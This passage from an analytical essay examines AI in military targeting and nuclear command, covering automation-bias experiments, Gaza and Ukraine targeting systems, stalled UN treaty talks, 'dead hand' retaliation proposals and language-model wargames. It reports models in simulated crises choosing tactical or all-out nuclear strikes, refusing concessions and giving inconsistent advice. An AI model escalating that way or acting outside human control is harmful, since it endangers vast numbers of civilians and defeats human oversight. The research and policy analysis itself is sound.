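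These figures count switches to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so they measure deference more than bias. Deference may also have been sensible, because participants could hardly tell the aircraft apart. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

The follow-up study by Kahn and colleagues distinguishes between following good advice and following bad advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers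 nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, as a careful user should. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't prove it, partly because the comparison group took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

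Neither experiment reproduced the cognitive overload that Zeng warned about. The participants judged one picture at a time, with nothing else to watch and nobody's life at stake. Even so, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and an officer with hundreds of recommendations to review would probably do worse. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice. This is only weak support for Zeng's worry, because participants also saw less of the evidence in those rounds, which made relying on the adviser more reasonable.

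People may resist a machine more when the question is openly moral. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. But *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found participants who doubted the machine's moral authority. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness", which is close to Zeng's premise. None of them mentioned following its advice blindly, though people who do so may not notice. Targeting software usually presents its output as a fact about who or what is in the picture, so it may never prompt this doubt.

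Better machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The argument for a human veto still holds, but the veto is less useful than it appears, and a commander who trusts it may approve more targets or accept a worse machine.

### AI targeting in recent wars

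Most of the AI targeting that researchers have documented is decision support. In Gaza, the Israeli military used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses several systems, including Delta, to combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven, which got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Kahn and colleagues, who summarise all these cases, say such systems were a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time.

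Early reports on Lavender said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the strikes instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. This would clear the operators of much of the blame, but it hardly helps the case for human control. Commanders who set a confidence level have decided how many mistakes to tolerate, and they may know nothing about the particular person who dies. The responsibility gap here seems to come more from decisions being made too far from the victim than from having no one to blame.

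Evidence about weapons that choose their own targets is thinner. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Turkey's Kargu-2, an attack drone that can find a particular person by facial recognition, reached battlefields in Libya, and that Russia's Lancet drone carries a computer for tracking targets on its own. They also say that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances. The two reports may differ mainly in what they count as autonomous.

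None of these accounts compares the error rates of AI-assisted and purely human targeting in the same war. Arkin's claim and the worry that easier targeting leads to more wrongful deaths therefore both remain untested in actual war.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

States have missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres proposed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

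Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", words Guterres had used in his message to the conference. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", ABC News reported.

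ABC News and Løvold both name Russia and the United States as obstacles, and neither blames China. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines these weapons very narrowly. Under its 2018 paper for the UN talks, a weapon qualifies only if it cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an unattributed definition with that last requirement because it leaves out most of the systems that armies have or will soon have.

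China is building its own military AI. The survey lists a large drone that can release swarms of smaller ones, an uncrewed patrol ship and a language model for military command, all at the demonstration stage. The government has also brought major universities into weapons work through a policy of combining civilian and military research. None of this contradicts China's stated position, because hardly any of it would fall under the ban, though Zeng's demand for human control over every AI-enabled weapon would cover all of it. Under China's definition, the ban in his network's 2022 draft would have almost no effect.

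Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The issue became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not dictate what the armed forces may lawfully do. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

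The company's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than Zeng's, which greater reliability would not resolve. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he acknowledged that they might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

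## The case for AI in nuclear command, and the replies

Zeng wants humans to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons, but that decision is one of several steps in a launch. Satellites and radars detect signs of an attack, and officers assess whether the signs are real. Planners draw up options for a response, most of them long before any crisis. The national leader then decides, and a chain of people transmits the order to the crews who launch the missiles. Zeng's nuclear rule leaves the steps other than the leader's decision open to AI.

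*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) explains that the people in the chain of command must both get an authorised order through and prevent an unauthorised launch. A state could replace all of them with software and still obey Zeng's rule, as long as a human gave the order. His demand for adequate control of every AI-enabled weapon might forbid this, but he did not say how it applies to nuclear command.

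The steps before the decision matter more. Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford University, imagines a fully automated process that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. The leader still decides, but knows about the supposed attack only through the software. Automation bias would make the recommendation even harder to reject.

AI could also influence the leader from outside the nuclear system. Shanahan, a retired American general, points out that ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems feed information into nuclear command, so leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see, for example when a language model has summarised an intelligence report. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

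In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Six months later, the commander of American nuclear forces said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from the quotation whether those streams include missile warnings. Still, a rule about the final decision is not enough if the leader cannot independently check the software's output.

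### Shrinking warning times and automatic retaliation

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might therefore need an automated response. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch.

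This resembles a naval gun that fires automatically within limits its crew has set. The president would have made real decisions beforehand, but software would decide whether an attack had begun, and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Zeng's rule would forbid such a system. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge AI's numerous failures, and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition as one learned the board game Go. They present automation as one of four options and say their main concern is the shrinking warning time. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the United States should not reopen the question of building a dead hand.

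A leader has to respond within six minutes only if waiting would leave the country unable to respond. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can usually wait. Lowther and McGiffin consider relying more on forces that could survive a first strike, but object that this would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. Automatic retaliation wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either, so it would save those lives only if it deterred the attack.

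The better argument for automation is that a country could lose its leadership in an attack. An enemy might attack if it expected to kill everyone who could order a response. A machine that would respond anyway removes that reason to attack, and if the deterrent works, the machine never fires. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

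But people can also provide this assurance. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in advance, as in Lowther and McGiffin's plan, but a human crew has to establish that the country has been destroyed.

The Soviet Union built something closer to an automatic response in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system could launch the remaining Soviet missiles very quickly once the leadership had activated it, and a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said it still works. Lowther and McGiffin add that Soviet leaders would have activated it only if they feared losing control of their forces. Most accounts also say that the sensors could not trigger a launch without a small crew of officers in a bunker. Perimeter is therefore a weak precedent for leaving the decision to software. It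 also does not show that automation deters attacks, since nobody had launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before Perimeter either.

A country with nuclear-armed submarines probably gains little from automation. If an enemy already thinks retaliation is 95% likely, raising that to 99% will rarely change its decision, but the risk of an accidental launch is present every day. The case is stronger for a country with a few vulnerable weapons. Lin and Shanahan both warn that AI might one day help locate submarines, which could make the largest nuclear powers' weapons vulnerable too.

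### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that one assessment in a million coincides with a real attack. The warning system detects every attack, but also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 assessments when there is no attack. In a million assessments, it will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one. A leader who fired at every alarm would therefore be wrong about 99% of the time, even though the system is right in 99.99% of its assessments.

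For 99% of alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million. A second warning system can achieve this. If radars are as reliable as the satellites and fail for unrelated reasons, both will raise a false alarm at the same time about once in 100 million assessments. But if AI merges the two data sets and nobody checks them separately, one software fault could defeat both safeguards.

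An alarm is also more likely to be genuine during a political crisis. If the chance that an assessment coincided with a real attack rose to one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would be genuine about 91% of the time, but firing would still carry a 9% risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The calculation applies to both humans and machines, since a machine could allow for the rarity of attacks if someone gave it the right probability. But nobody has enough data to estimate that probability well.

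On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors the alarm was false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Petrov's case proves that a warning system can be badly wrong and that a person can notice, but not that people usually do. The crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification, and another officer in Petrov's place might have passed on the alarm. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted it, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. The case is also of limited use to Zeng because Petrov was assessing an attack and had no authority to order a launch, so Zeng's nuclear rule would have allowed the Soviet Union to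 replace him with software.

Lin cites an incident from November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond those data to find the mistake. A machine with its own link to the radars might have caught it, but only if its designers had foreseen the need for that link.

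Lin leaves room for AI in nuclear work. It could predict when missile parts will fail, plan cruise missile routes before a conflict, or help check who should have access to the weapons. He considers a use less risky if mistakes matter little, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, and they can compare it with a clear right answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and someone can limit the damage when it fails.

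Predicting when a part will fail meets most of these conditions, but deciding within minutes whether a radar track is a nuclear attack meets few, mainly because a mistake could be catastrophic and there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. Yet Lin also lists combining sensor data among the uses that might help. If AI cut the assessment from four minutes to one, a leader with six minutes of warning would have five minutes to decide instead of two. This is a good argument for AI in the early steps, provided someone uses the extra time to check its output.

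### Whether anyone wants to give up the decision

Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to allow this, because political leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Armed forces also need AI less here than in conventional war, where it helps them find moving targets and strike them repeatedly. Nuclear targets are usually large, and planners choose most of them in advance. If this is right, Zeng's rule forbids something governments do not want to do anyway.

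The article makes the same argument about China. The chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch, and the armed forces want AI that carries out Beijing's orders. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But work on nuclear command is unlikely to appear in published requests, so this is weak evidence about secret programmes. The point about the chairman is more persuasive, since a leader who has concentrated so much power has little reason to share it with software.

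Lin's claim is slightly too strong, because Lowther and McGiffin did suggest a system in which AI would choose and direct the response, but the objection is largely right about leaders' intentions. Zeng's rule would be easier to dismiss if only intentions mattered, but a leader could keep the decision and still lose control of it. AI Frontiers says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, but in Lin's automated process the leader has only the machine's advice on which to base a judgement.

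The rule could also restrain a future leader who is more frightened of a surprise attack. AI Frontiers instead favors regulating weapons that shorten the time for deliberation, especially hypersonic ones. Such regulation would also reduce the time pressure that motivates Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulations to study what language models might recommend in a nuclear crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe an early experiment with five models, a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and most occasionally made violent or nuclear moves.

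Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times: Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

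GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. However, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect without nuclear weapons: war broke out in 65% of ordinary games and in every game whose length the models knew in advance. A short missile warning also imposes a deadline, so a model that seems restrained in tests without one may give different advice in a real emergency.

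Press coverage made Payne's results sound worse than they were. AI Frontiers repeats the claim that the models resorted to nuclear weapons "95% of the time" and accepts a headline calling them more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The 95% is the share of games in which this happened, not the share of decisions, and the study had no human players for comparison. Payne's scenarios also included leaders inclined to take risks.

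A larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among responses to 76 crises, varying the countries and wording and asking each question five times. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

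The length of Payne's games can explain part of the gap between the two results. An average game involved about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. That is still well below the 95% Payne found, so playing against an opponent and Payne's scenarios probably also made the models more aggressive.

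The models' inconsistency may matter more for decision support. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers were the same for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

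The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which they advised a nuclear power against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. The game was artificial, since launching guaranteed victory and the instructions never mentioned civilians.

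The Japanese answers often referred to moral costs, but a leader could not rely on a concern for human life that depends so much on the language the AI reasons in. These answers therefore don't clearly count against Zeng's claim that AI does not understand life and death.

None of these experiments shows how a human leader would use the advice or compares the models with people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues also offered only fixed answers, which left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. The results are still a warning about using language models to draw up options. A leader who saw one confident recommendation would not know that the same model might have given different advice a minute later. Staff could reduce this danger by asking the model several times and showing the leader how much the answers varied.

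### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues report that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in scope. In 2022, the United States pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That pledge goes further than Zeng's rule, because informing a decision could include assessing an attack. But Lin notes that nobody has settled how much "the loop" includes.

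The same year, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. A joint paper by Britain, France and the United States repeated the commitment on informing and executing decisions, although Shanahan observes that it never mentions AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the closest to Zeng's rule, but it is not binding and has the same gap, since it covers only the decision.

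On 1 December 2025, two years after Guterres called for human control of nuclear weapons, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

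The United States, Britain and France objected that the text put to the vote ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. These governments may accept a rule about the final decision and still want freedom to use AI in the earlier steps, so the vote does not mean that they want machines to launch their weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

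Lin thinks that no agreement limiting AI in nuclear command could be verified. As with autonomous drones, the difference between a permitted system and a banned one lies in software, and its owner could disguise what the code is for. This matters less for the final decision, which leaders have their own reasons to keep, than for warning and assessment, where AI could save time and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Lin therefore puts more hope in restraint that each state adopts on its own. A government can keep a second, independent warning system, or a person with the authority to doubt the first, without inspecting a rival's computers.
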